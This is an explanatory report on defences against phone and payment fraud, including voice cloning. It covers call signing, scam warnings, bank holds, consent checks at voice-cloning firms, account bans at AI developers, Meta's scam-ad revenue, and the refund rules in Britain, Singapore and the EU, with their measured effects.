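The system works only on networks that carry calls by internet technology, so the record can get lost if a call crosses an older network on the way. According to TNS (2025), a firm that sells call-screening services, 84% of calls between the largest companies were signed in the first half of 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share across the whole network much lower, at 54.8%, based on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its software. That is the highest share TransNexus has recorded.

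The ratings help somewhat in telling robocalls (automated calls, some of them lawful) from other calls. In August, 1.6% of calls rated A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those rated C. But so many more calls are rated A that, by TransNexus's figures, about two in five of the rated robocalls had an A. The phone company that sells the line also rates its calls, and a few companies seem to give A ratings too readily. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. TNS also reports less assurance that calls rated A are legitimate, and the FCC wants to set firmer conditions for each rating and cut off companies that let illegal calls through.

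If a scammer faked the granddaughter's number, the most this system could do is block the call or show the grandfather a warning. He couldn't conclude anything if the call lacked a sign that the number was genuine, because nearly half of all calls arrive without a signature. A scammer who rents a number legitimately and then lies about who he is can also get an A rating.

British companies rely more on where a call enters the country. Calls from abroad that show a British landline number are usually fake, so the companies block most of them. BT began doing this voluntarily and stopped up to a million calls a day within the first month, according to *Clamping down on scam calls from abroad* by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The major phone companies now block about 1% of all calls entering their networks as suspected scam or nuisance calls. Many still get through. In a February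 2026 survey, 37% of phone users said they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months.

Mobile numbers are harder to block, because people travelling abroad really do ring home from British numbers. When a traveller's phone uses a newer mobile network, the call passes through their own phone company, which can confirm that it is genuine. Calls over older networks may reach Britain without that check, so the companies have let them through. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) found that about six times as many calls arrived with British mobile numbers as the mobile companies knew to be genuine. For individual companies, the ratio ranged from four to thirteen. Some of the difference comes from legitimate internet phone services, but the regulator had no data that could separate those calls from fakes.

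From July 2027, Ofcom expects companies to hide the number on calls from abroad that they can't verify. The grandfather's phone would still ring, but it would show "withheld" instead of his granddaughter's name and photograph, the most convincing part of the disguise. The gain may be modest for calls from strangers. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people said they were likely to answer an unknown British mobile number and 17% a withheld one. If people behave as they say, hiding the number would cut the calls they answer by less than a third.

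A call from a real granddaughter may also show as "withheld" if she rings from a place with an old network, so her grandfather may ignore it. Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia avoid some of this by asking the company that owns the number, as the call comes in, whether the customer is abroad. Ofcom judged that Britain has no shared system on which to build such a check.

Some phone companies told Ofcom that criminals may have switched to fake mobile numbers after companies started blocking fake landline ones. The new measure doesn't cover scammers who use real British SIM cards or call through apps such as WhatsApp. Mobile operators already filter text messages, and their tools blocked about 50 million a month in early 2025, according to Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers*. That figure doesn't show how many scam texts got through or how many genuine ones were blocked by mistake.

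### Warnings during the call

Phone makers can examine what a caller says, which a phone company can't do by checking the number. In 2024 Google previewed an Android feature that uses a small AI model on the phone to look for patterns of known scams during a call. If a caller claims to be protecting the customer's savings, the phone displays a warning that banks never ask people to move money to keep it safe, with a button to hang up. This could work against human scammers as well as cloned voices, because it depends on what the caller says rather than how the voice sounds.

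Published error rates for such warnings are hard to find. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the idea on people who weren't expecting it. The researchers cold-called 72 people, half of them legally blind, with a recorded scam about interest rates or social security numbers. Some heard no warning, some a short spoken one, and some a longer one that explained the trick. The recording told them to press 1, and the researchers asked for their consent only afterwards.

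Only two people pressed 1, both after hearing the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. The researchers conclude that the warnings work, but their results can't show this because nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1 either. If the groups were equal, that group had only 24 people, too few to measure a warning's effect on a scam that rarely succeeds. The researchers also placed only scam calls, so they didn't test how often a warning would interrupt a call from a real bank or relative.

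Mistaken scam labels can do harm. Sharevski and colleagues found that when a phone wrongly marks a call "Scam Likely", software that reads the screen aloud may leave out the number, so a blind person can't tell that she knows the caller. Participants also worried about a phone listening to their conversations. Google planned to leave the listening feature off by default, which respects that worry, but the people most likely to turn it on are already alert to scams.

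### The bank's last look

The grandfather's bank can still act after the caller has convinced him. Before he pays, it can check with the receiving bank whether the name he typed matches the name on the account, and tell him the result. This exposes a caller who says the money is going to a court when the account belongs to a stranger. It doesn't help if the caller gives the account holder's real name and calls him the lawyer's assistant, or has told the grandfather to expect a mismatch. British banks have made these checks for several years, and fraud victims there still lost £1.28 billion in 2025, according to a banking industry figure that Ofcom quotes. How much they would have lost without the checks is unknown.

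A bank can also hold a payment that is unusual for the customer, such as a large first transfer to a new account. To decide when this is worthwhile, it has to weigh two kinds of mistake. A hold makes sense when

chance of fraud × money saved > chance that the payment is genuine × cost of the delay.

Suppose that holding a payment for a day causes an honest customer $5 worth of trouble and that stopping a fraud saves $2,000. Customers as a group then benefit from a hold whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about one in 400. A bank that doesn't have to refund victims would require a much higher chance of fraud, because it hears from the customers it delays but doesn't bear the losses it prevents.

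A delay also has to be long enough for someone to discover the scam. The grandfather's family can use the time to ring his granddaughter, but only if he tells them or the bank asks him a good question. Deborah Del Mastro, the victim of the fake kidnapping, wired her money from several places, which made any one clerk less likely to notice something odd.

Alerts in a bank's own app help protect customers from callers who pretend to be the bank. The app can show whether the bank is on the phone with the customer, so someone who opens it during a fake call can see that the caller isn't from the bank. With Commonwealth Bank's CallerCheck, the customer has to ask for a message, whereas a notice that appears automatically also helps people who suspect nothing. Neither would have helped the grandfather, whose caller never mentioned a bank. Banks seldom publish how many genuine payments they hold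 by mistake or how many customers still pay after a warning, so outsiders can't easily tell which of these measures saves the most money.

### Firms that sell cloned voices

A voice-cloning firm could prevent the fake granddaughter's call by checking that the real one had agreed to have her voice copied. In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested six popular services for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Researchers could "easily create" a clone from public recordings with those four, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). The four firms asked users only to confirm, typically by ticking a box, that they had the right to copy the voice.

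The fifth service asked for a live recording, but the researchers easily got round that, according to NBC Miami. The sixth, Descript, required the speaker to record a particular statement of consent, which worked somewhat better. A scammer with only a holiday video of the granddaughter has no recording of her reading that statement. But a scammer who can clone her voice with another firm's tool may be able to fake her consent, so the safeguard depends partly on other firms.

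Claburn, a journalist at The Register, reported that four of the six firms also let anyone open an account with only a name and an email address. Customers could therefore easily give a false name, which would have left the police with little information to investigate a fraud. Consumer Reports wanted the firms to at least verify consent by technical means and identify their customers.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full test. The closest thing is a July 2026 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, in which the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleges that one of the six firms still relied on little more than a tick-box and could produce a realistic clone from seconds of audio. The Federation is a campaigning group and no regulator has yet ruled on its complaint, but the allegation suggests that more than a year of bad publicity hadn't changed that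 firm's practice.

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four voice-cloning firms, asking how many users they had banned for fraud and how many forbidden clones they had caught before the software produced them. The letters, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cite another test, from 2024, in which the news outlet Proof found few safeguards at eight services. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs, one of the four firms, said it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses both software and staff to look for violations. The other three didn't immediately respond. A ban on celebrity voices may reduce fake investment advertisements, but it doesn't stop scammers from cloning the granddaughter's voice, because she isn't a public figure.

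Voice cloning would continue even if every company offering it demanded proof of consent. Claburn reported that the Consumer Reports study's author accepted that freely available cloning software complicates matters. Hassan's letters quote security researchers who found that cloning a voice during a live conversation was within reach of people "with even limited technical and financial means". Consent checks would still remove the easiest route for scammers with no technical skill, who would then have to set up cloning software themselves instead of using a website.

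### What AI developers can refuse

Chatbot companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. They can also run separate filters on questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Each method has trouble with fraud because the requests and the resulting messages look ordinary. A request for a message from a frightened granddaughter might come from a novelist, and a phishing email looks much like a real reminder from a bank.

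An account's history reveals more than any single request. One script about a family emergency is unremarkable, but 500 scripts with different names, home towns and grandparents are hard to explain innocently, so closing accounts is probably more useful against fraud than refusing individual requests. In data it gave Verizon, Anthropic identified 793 offenders in the year to February 2026, but nobody knows how many there were in total, so we can't tell what share it caught. A banned user may also return under another name or buy access from a reseller, in which case the developer sees only the reseller's account.

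These controls don't work on an open-weight model running on the criminal's own computer, because the developer never sees the requests and anyone who has the files can train away the refusals. Microsoft estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by about seven months in attacks on computer systems. The delay matters less for fraud, because writing a fluent email or a believable phone script doesn't require the newest model. Controls at AI developers are therefore likely to do more against difficult attacks on software than against scams like the call to the grandfather.

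### When stopping fraud costs money

Every safeguard described so far sometimes turns away honest customers. Ousat and colleagues say companies moved from puzzles to invisible checks largely because puzzles lost them customers and sales. Requiring a consent statement can put off a podcaster who wants a quick copy of her own voice, and holding a payment can annoy somebody buying a car. The company bears the cost of putting off customers, but much of the harm from a missed fraud falls on others.

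Social media platforms have a stronger reason not to block fraud, because fraudsters are their customers. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, based on internal documents. The articles, which appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, report that Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud, which brought in about $7 billion a year. The documents don't separate advertisements made with AI, but investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses that the FBI records, and some of their victims are reached through advertising.

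Meta's systems flagged many of these advertisers as suspicious, but the company banned only those the systems were at least 95% certain were committing fraud. By the same reasoning as for the bank's delays, that threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudulent one continue. In the invented bank example, missing a fraud was 400 times as bad as delaying an honest customer. A ban can ruin a small business, unlike a day's delay, but Meta's threshold still gives little weight to the people who lose their savings.

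Meta charged advertisers below the threshold more to show their advertisements. It sells space by auction, so a surcharge makes suspected fraudsters win less often, but Meta also earns more from each fraudulent advertisement it does show. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that tests of the surcharge had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

The documents also show that, in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. If 10.1% of revenue came from scams and banned goods, as Meta had estimated for 2024, the team could have removed only about 1.5% of that income. Meta as a whole aimed for a larger cut, from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. In one document, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, it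 put its income from the scam advertisements with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months.

Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He said the 10.1% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit or that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million of them in 2025. The number of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many scam advertisements remained. The fall in reports is more informative, provided that users didn't just stop reporting.

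Meta's treatment of its Chinese advertisers is the best evidence of what it could do when it tried. According to Reuters' second article, from December 2025, Meta estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The figures suggest that Meta could refuse roughly half of this income, at least for a time.

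Meta's handling of complaints also matters for account takeover. In October 2024, a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force lost control of her Facebook account, according to the Pulitzer Prizes collection. The intruder posted as her about cryptocurrency profits. She reported it several times, and by her estimate her friends and colleagues sent Meta more than 100 reports, but the account stayed up for more than a month. Mike Lavery, a former colleague, lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend, and at least four other military colleagues lost money. A stronger login might have kept the intruder out, but after the takeover only Meta could remove him. In a 2023 document, Meta estimated that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about fraudsters messaging them.

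### What firms did without being told

Companies have introduced some of these protections on their own and left others until a regulator stepped in.

| Protection | Who acted, and when |
|---|---|
| Two-step login turned on automatically | Google, unprompted, from 2021 |
| No password on new accounts | Microsoft, unprompted, from 2025 |
| Removing passwords from old personal accounts | Microsoft leaves this to the owner |
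| Blocking foreign calls that show British landline numbers | BT volunteered; Ofcom's guidance made it standard practice |
| Signing American calls | Phone companies, under FCC rules, with gaps on older networks |
| Hiding unverified British mobile numbers on calls from abroad | Ofcom's guidance, from July 2027 |
| Proof of consent for a cloned voice | One of six firms in the Consumer Reports test had a somewhat effective check |
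| Removing likely scam advertisers | Meta, in part; it banned only near-certain cases |

Companies have adopted safeguards fastest when doing so also saved them trouble. Passkeys, for example, spare Microsoft some of the cost of forgotten passwords. Companies have moved slowly when a safeguard would turn away paying customers, as with the voice-cloning firms and Meta's auctions. A company also gains little by going first when a safeguard works only if many companies adopt it. A phone company that signs every call it sends mainly protects other companies' customers, and its own customers benefit only when other phone companies sign their calls too.

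Google's automatic enrolment fits this pattern less well. The second sign-in step was a nuisance for many of those 150 million people, and Google risked annoying them to protect accounts that many hadn't thought to protect.

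## Have government rules on companies reduced losses?

Some government rules on companies have probably reduced losses, but total fraud was still growing in Britain and the EU in the latest figures. Rules on logins and payment approvals have made it harder for a thief to spend from someone else's account. They do little when the account's owner sends the money, as the grandfather did, so regulators have turned to deciding who must pay when that happens.

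### A second proof for payments

Since 2020 the EU has required payment firms to use strong customer authentication, a form of MFA, when customers log in to a payment account or pay electronically. Customers must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something about their body (a fingerprint). For online payments, the firm must also tie the customer's approval to the amount and the recipient, so a thief who obtains a code for a €20 purchase can't use it to move €2,000.

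Card payments with strong authentication had less fraud than those without it, according to the latest figures from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which run to the end of 2024 (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where the law doesn't require strong authentication and firms often don't use it.

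We can't attribute the whole 17-fold gap to the rule. Payments to distant sellers may have been riskier anyway. Thieves also have good reason to use stolen card details where nobody asks for a second proof of identity, so the rule may have pushed some fraud outside the area.

The EBA found the benefit less clear for bank transfers. One likely reason is that firms may skip the second proof for some transfers. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) lists the main exemptions: secure company payment systems, regular payments, and transfers to trusted recipients or between a customer's own accounts. Fraud through the company systems was extremely rare, but some payments to trusted recipients and own accounts were riskier.

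A made-up example shows how this can hide the rule's effect. Suppose ordinary transfers would suffer ten frauds per million without a second proof, and the proof prevents nine of them. Suppose exempt transfers also suffer one fraud per million, because most go to familiar accounts. Comparing the two fraud rates would then make the second proof look useless, although it prevented 90% of the fraud on ordinary transfers.

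The other likely reason is that many victims approve the payment themselves. In 2024 customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through fraudulent transfers, mainly because criminals had tricked them into paying.

Britain kept the same requirement after leaving the EU. UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks and payment firms, reported that losses from unauthorised fraud, in which somebody else makes the payment, fell by 5% to £703.4 million in 2025. Thefts through online, phone and mobile banking fell by 27%. But losses from authorised fraud, in which criminals trick customers into paying, rose by 19% to £576.4 million.

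### Text-message codes and default passwords

Some regulators have decided that a code sent by text isn't good enough as a second proof of identity. In July 2024 Singapore's central bank and banking association announced that, within about three months, the major retail banks would stop accepting one-time codes for logins from customers who had set up approval in the bank's app. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates gave banks until March 2026 to replace codes sent by text and email.

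India hasn't gone as far. Since April 2026 its central bank has required two forms of authentication for domestic digital payments, and for most of them at least one must be unique to that payment. Text-message codes still qualify. A bank or card issuer that ignores the rules must fully refund any customer who loses money as a result.

Persuasive callers and relay phishing can still get past app approval, so Singapore and the Emirates have removed the weakest common login method without making logins phishing-resistant. None of the three regulators appears to have published figures that separate the effect of these changes from that of other steps banks took at the time.

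Since 29 April 2024, Britain has required makers of routers, cameras, televisions and other connected consumer products to give each device its own password or let the buyer set one. They must also say how long they will supply security updates and whom to contact about a flaw. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

A default password shared by a whole product line lets an attacker open thousands of devices with one guess. Attackers can then use those devices to hide where their login attempts come from. The ban on these passwords therefore protects other people as well as the buyer. Nobody appears to have measured how many account takeovers it has prevented, which would be difficult. Devices sold before April 2024 will stay in homes for years, and an attacker can use a hijacked camera in any country against an account in Britain.

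### Singapore's register of text senders

A text message can display a name instead of a phone number. Phones group messages by that name, so a scammer who used a bank's name could make a message appear directly under the bank's genuine ones. In March 2022 Singapore set up a register where organisations could reserve their names. Registration became compulsory in January 2023 for every organisation that sends texts under a name. Phone companies at first labelled messages from unregistered names "Likely-SCAM" and later blocked them.

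*Anti Scam Measures*, a page from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, credits the register with a 64% fall in text scams between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The share of all scam reports that involved texts fell from 10% in 2021 to about 8%.

Those two figures are consistent only if the starting quarter was unusual. If the number of scam reports had stayed level, a 64% fall would have cut a 10% share to 3.6%. Total reports rose in 2022, so the last quarter of 2021 must have been far worse than the rest of that year. In December 2021, a wave of fake texts in the name of OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, helped criminals steal about S$13.7 million from some 790 customers. Part of the fall was therefore a return to normal. Early in 2022, banks also stopped putting links in texts to customers, which made fake texts easier to recognise.

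The comparison also ends before registration became compulsory. The government had phone companies filter suspicious texts at the same time, according to IMDA, so even a good later comparison would measure the combined effect of both changes.

Closing this route didn't immediately reduce scams overall. Reports rose from about 31,700 in 2022 to 46,600 in 2023, the first year of the compulsory register, and to 51,501 in 2024. They then fell by 27.6% to 37,308 in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Losses fell less, by 17.9% to S$913.1 million, so the average loss per case rose from about S$21,600 to S$24,500. Cases of criminals posing as government officials rose by 123.6%.

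Several measures could explain the 2025 fall in losses. By then banks had dropped login codes for many customers, a new rule on sharing losses was in force, and from July the police could order banks to restrict the accounts of people they believed were being scammed.

### Britain makes banks refund victims

Britain has the best evidence on rules about who bears fraud losses. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending money from one British account to another. The customer's firm must normally pay the refund within five business days, and the firm that received the money must reimburse half of it. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities for up to £85,000 per claim, and firms may deduct up to £100 from each claim.

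Before then, refunds depended mainly on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, while most of the others refunded far less. The new rule changed how much each firm stood to lose. The table shows this for a hypothetical £100 loss that qualifies for a full refund, leaving out the deduction.

| Firm | What it paid before | What it pays now |
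|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank, if it already refunded everyone | £100 | £50 |
| Victim's bank, if it refunded nobody | £0 | £50 |
| Bank where the scammer's account is | £0 | £50 |

The change was greatest for the bank that holds the scammer's account. That bank is well placed to notice a new account that receives money from strangers and is emptied within minutes, but it used to have little financial reason to look. A bank that already refunded every victim now pays less for each scam on its own customers, but it also shares the cost when a scammer uses one of its accounts.

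The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers the rule's first year. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the customer makes herself.) The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

PSR (2026) reports a higher figure, with victims getting back 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. That percentage covers only claims that firms accepted as falling under the rule, about 301,500 of the 438,300 that customers made. Frontier's 65% covers nearly all confirmed scams over Faster Payments, the system that carries most British transfers, including many scams that the rule leaves out. It is therefore the better guide to what victims as a group can expect.

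Frontier also found that monthly losses from scams over Faster Payments were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. For every £1 million that people sent, £116 was lost to scams, down from £181. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. It rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams such as sales of goods that don't exist.

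### Why another set of figures shows a rise

The industry's own statistics seem to contradict this. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that losses from authorised fraud over the same payment system rose 21%, from £380.2 million in 2023 to £460.9 million in 2025.

Frontier and UK Finance disagree mostly because they date scams differently. Frontier assigns each scam to the month when the victim paid, and UK Finance to the period when the bank closed the case. These dates can be far apart for investment scams, because victims may think for a year or more that their money is growing. Frontier cites data from Refundee, a company that pursues refunds for victims, suggesting that people may take 18 months on average to report such a scam. Many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 therefore began before the rule. Investment scams account for £113.7 million of the £116.7 million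 rise in all authorised fraud between 2023 and 2025.

The same delay weakens Frontier's result, because its comparison includes only scams that victims reported within six months. The 21% fall is therefore little evidence about investment scams, which cost British victims more than any other type.

Authorised fraud losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The rule had been in force for over a year when that period began, so fewer of these cases can date from before it than in earlier figures. But the totals include payments abroad and by larger companies, which the rule doesn't cover. Claims that qualify for refunds were steadier. The regulator counted about 58,400 in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the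 third quarter of 2025. The rule may still be holding down the losses it covers while others grow.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

Frontier's best evidence comes from comparing firms. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to all the payments they received, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. One would expect this if firms responded to the new cost, since those receiving the most scam money had the most to lose.

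But firms with extreme figures in one year tend to have less extreme ones the next, whatever the government does. Some of the worst performers were also young firms that might have improved their weak fraud checks anyway. Chance alone is unlikely to explain cuts of 52% or more at all five firms, but these influences probably account for some of the gap.

Interviews suggest that the refund rule led some firms to do more to prevent scams. One firm that hadn't signed the old code told Frontier that refunds were "the main driver behind the investment" in new checks. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm then added software to spot scams, clearer warnings and a way to hold risky payments. Firms already refunding victims said the rule sped up work they had planned. Firms have some reason to stress the cost of a rule they would like to soften, but their accounts agree with the pattern in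 the payment data.

The regulator also publishes tables comparing firms' records on fraud and refunds. Firms mainly used the tables to compare themselves with one another, and Frontier found no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. Having to pay for the losses changed firms' behaviour more than the publicity did.

### One phone call under different rules

Suppose a woman hears her son's cloned voice asking for £9,000 for a lawyer, and she sends it from her banking app.

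If she lives in Britain and the money goes to another British account, she is probably entitled to a refund. She must report the scam promptly, and within 13 months. Her bank can deduct £100 and refund the other £8,900. The receiving bank owes her bank half of that, so each loses £4,450. Her bank can refuse only if she was grossly careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning that this payment looked like a scam. The bank can't refuse on those grounds or deduct the £100 if a vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.

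A victim's choice of bank still affects whether she is reimbursed. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others rejected none for that reason. Some firms judged the customer vulnerable in only 2% of claims, and others in as many as 38%. Banks can also cap reimbursement at £85,000, so a victim who sent £100,000 could lose £15,000, but more than 99% of eligible claims are below the cap.

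The route the money takes matters more. A victim has no right to a refund under this rule if the caller persuades her to wire the money abroad, as happened to Deborah Del Mastro, who sent money to Mexico. The same is generally true if she first moves the money to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it on from there.

If she lives in Singapore, she bears the whole loss unless the police recover the money or her bank chooses to help. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phishing in which a victim enters her credentials on a fake site and a criminal then makes payments she never approved. This woman spoke to a caller and made the payment herself, so the framework doesn't apply.

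A phishing victim in Singapore gets her money back only if her bank or phone company broke a specific duty. The bank has to send instant alerts about payments, provide a way to freeze the account at any hour, and delay risky actions for 12 hours after somebody sets up the bank's login app on a new device. If the bank failed to do any of these and the failure is linked to the loss, it covers the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block fake sender names or filter harmful links, the phone company pays.

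Britain requires banks to reimburse victims even when the bank made no mistake, which gives banks a reason to try anything that might prevent fraud, including methods no regulator has thought of. Singapore requires companies to pay only when they made a mistake. Its rule sets out exactly what companies must do, but gives them no further financial reason to prevent losses once they have complied.

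Australia also chose to place duties on companies when its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law can require banks, phone companies and large online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million. Victims can claim compensation from a company that broke its duties. The duties apply to an industry only after a minister designates it, and detailed codes follow, so there is no meaningful record yet of their effect on losses.

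In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed new rules that will require payment firms to refund customers tricked by a caller posing as the firm. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it will have to compensate payment firms for the resulting refunds. The agreement gives companies a long transition period, so it can't have affected any figures published so far.

| Rules | Who bears the loss from the cloned-voice call |
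|---|---|
| Britain, money sent to a British account | The two banks, apart from up to £100 |
| Britain, money sent abroad | The customer |
| Singapore | The customer |
| Australia, once the duties apply | The customer, unless a company broke its duties |
| EU, once the new rules apply | The customer, because the caller posed as a relative and not as her bank |

### Do refunds make customers careless?

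The British regulator sees no sign that people take less care when they expect a refund. It points out that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

The low rejection rate is weak evidence because it depends on the banks as well as the customers. Firms told Frontier that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. If customers became more reckless but banks couldn't prove it, the rate would stay low. There is also no earlier rate to compare with, because the exception came in with the rule.

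Low public awareness is better evidence that the policy didn't make most people careless. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew it existed, so most people couldn't have changed their behaviour because of it. In a survey of victims, PSR (2025) found that over a third had received no refund, and about half of those had never asked for one. Awareness may have grown since then, and more people may now be tempted to be careless.

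The figures for different scams point the same way. The table uses UK Finance's data for the scams that mainly affect individuals.

| Type of scam | Share of losses returned, 2025 | Change in losses from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as police or bank staff | 80% | down 18% |
| Other impersonation | 80% | down 1% |
| Goods that never arrive | 78% | up 20% |
| Romance | 67% | up 23% |
| Fee for a prize, loan or deposit | 60% | up 65% |
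| Investment | 48% | up 40% |

If refunds were making people reckless, losses should have grown fastest where victims got the most money back. On the whole they grew fastest where victims got less. This doesn't prove that refunds encourage caution, since criminals may simply have moved to scams that banks find harder to stop and harder to classify. (None of UK Finance's types is specific to callers who pose as relatives, so the figures can't show how many cloned-voice calls succeeded.)

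Some people might also invent a scam to get a refund. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value after confirming this kind of fraud, and a few firms suspected more that they couldn't prove.

### Do scams move somewhere else?

Some rules probably have. Criminals lose out when a bank stops a scam payment, but not when it refunds the victim. A British bank has more to lose from a scam payment within Britain than from one sent abroad, so it has more reason to hold the domestic payment.

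Losses from scam payments sent abroad stayed between £22.7 million and £28.3 million a year from 2020 to 2023, then rose to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. Frontier estimates that private customers accounted for £39 million of the increase since 2023, equal to more than half of the £73 million fall in losses it measured inside Britain. It couldn't tell how much of the increase the rule caused, but most of the people it interviewed believed that criminals were adapting.

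Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, according to a rough estimate scaled up from 13 firms. The growth began in the second quarter of 2023, before the regulator had settled the rule, and probably also reflects the spread of cryptocurrency. Frontier already included many of these payments in the total it found had fallen, so subtracting them from that fall would count them twice.

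The British refund rule also leaves out the companies through which scams begin, so a social media platform that sells an advertisement to a fraudster owes nothing when somebody falls for it. In 2025, 66% of authorised fraud cases started online and accounted for 32% of the losses, while 17% started by phone or text and accounted for 28%. UK Finance's members couldn't tell where about a quarter of the losses began. UK Finance wants technology and phone companies to contribute to the cost, though it represents the firms that now pay the refunds and so has an interest in sharing the bill. The regulator, the PSR, has promised to name by the end of 2026 the platforms that criminals use most, and it said in response to Frontier's findings that it wanted technology and phone companies to play their part.

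### What happens to honest customers?

Banks that must pay for fraud will hold more payments, and some of those payments will be genuine. Frontier found that customers faced more questions and delays, mainly on transfers abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges, and on accounts that criminals seemed to be using to pass on stolen money. Banks also gave more attention to customers they considered vulnerable, which can protect an older person from a scam but can also make her justify ordinary spending.

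The evaluation found no clear sign that people had stopped using Faster Payments, whose traffic kept growing. But total traffic is a poor measure of whether banks are wrongly holding genuine payments. The system carries more than five billion payments a year, so a million wrongly held payments would be 0.02% of the total, too few to change the trend. A count of genuine payments that banks delayed or refused would measure the problem, but neither the regulator nor Frontier gives one.

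Some of the people Frontier interviewed feared that firms would stop serving customers who seemed risky, such as people who often send money abroad, which would be worse for those customers than a delay. Frontier found no clear evidence of serious harm to the market in the first year, though it warned that such effects could take longer to appear. Refund costs have put pressure on some small firms. At one firm, they rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue, whereas most firms' costs fell or rose by less than 0.5%.

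### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

Comparing the years before and after a rule can make the rule seem responsible for a change that was already under way. In Britain, scams in which callers pose as police or bank staff fell by 64% between 2021 and 2023, from 29,406 cases to 10,594, according to UK Finance. They fell by a further 43%, to 6,016, between 2023 and 2025, the period in which refunds became compulsory. UK Finance attributes most of the decline to publicity campaigns and to warnings that customers see when they pay. Phone companies had also begun blocking fake numbers before refunds became compulsory.

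Australia had a similar fall without a refund rule. Reported scam losses there dropped by about a quarter in 2024, to roughly A$2 billion, before parliament had passed its new law. If British losses would have fallen similarly without the refund rule, the rule deserves less credit than Frontier gives it.

Frontier's main estimate assumes that losses would have stayed at their 2023 level without the rule. Frontier calls this cautious because growing online payments and criminals' use of AI would probably have pushed losses up. Its assumption that losses would have risen is plausible, but the conclusion about the rule's effect depends on it.

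The rule's measured benefit is the £73 million fall in fraud. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on checks, claims and paperwork, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported, and subtracting the £39 million rise in scam payments abroad, gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still concludes that the rule is probably worth having. On these figures alone, it roughly breaks even for the country and moves much of the loss from victims to banks. The calculation leaves out the distress victims avoid and the time honest customers lose, because nobody has reliably valued either in money.

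The bigger problem is that the rule applied to every firm on the same day, leaving no British customers without it for comparison. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026, decide in May 2027 and bring them in within six months, according to PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). It could apply a change first to a randomly chosen half of the firms and compare losses between the two halves. Criminals would probably shift towards the firms still waiting, though, which would make the change look more effective than it was.

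## What can only a state do, and where does it fall short?

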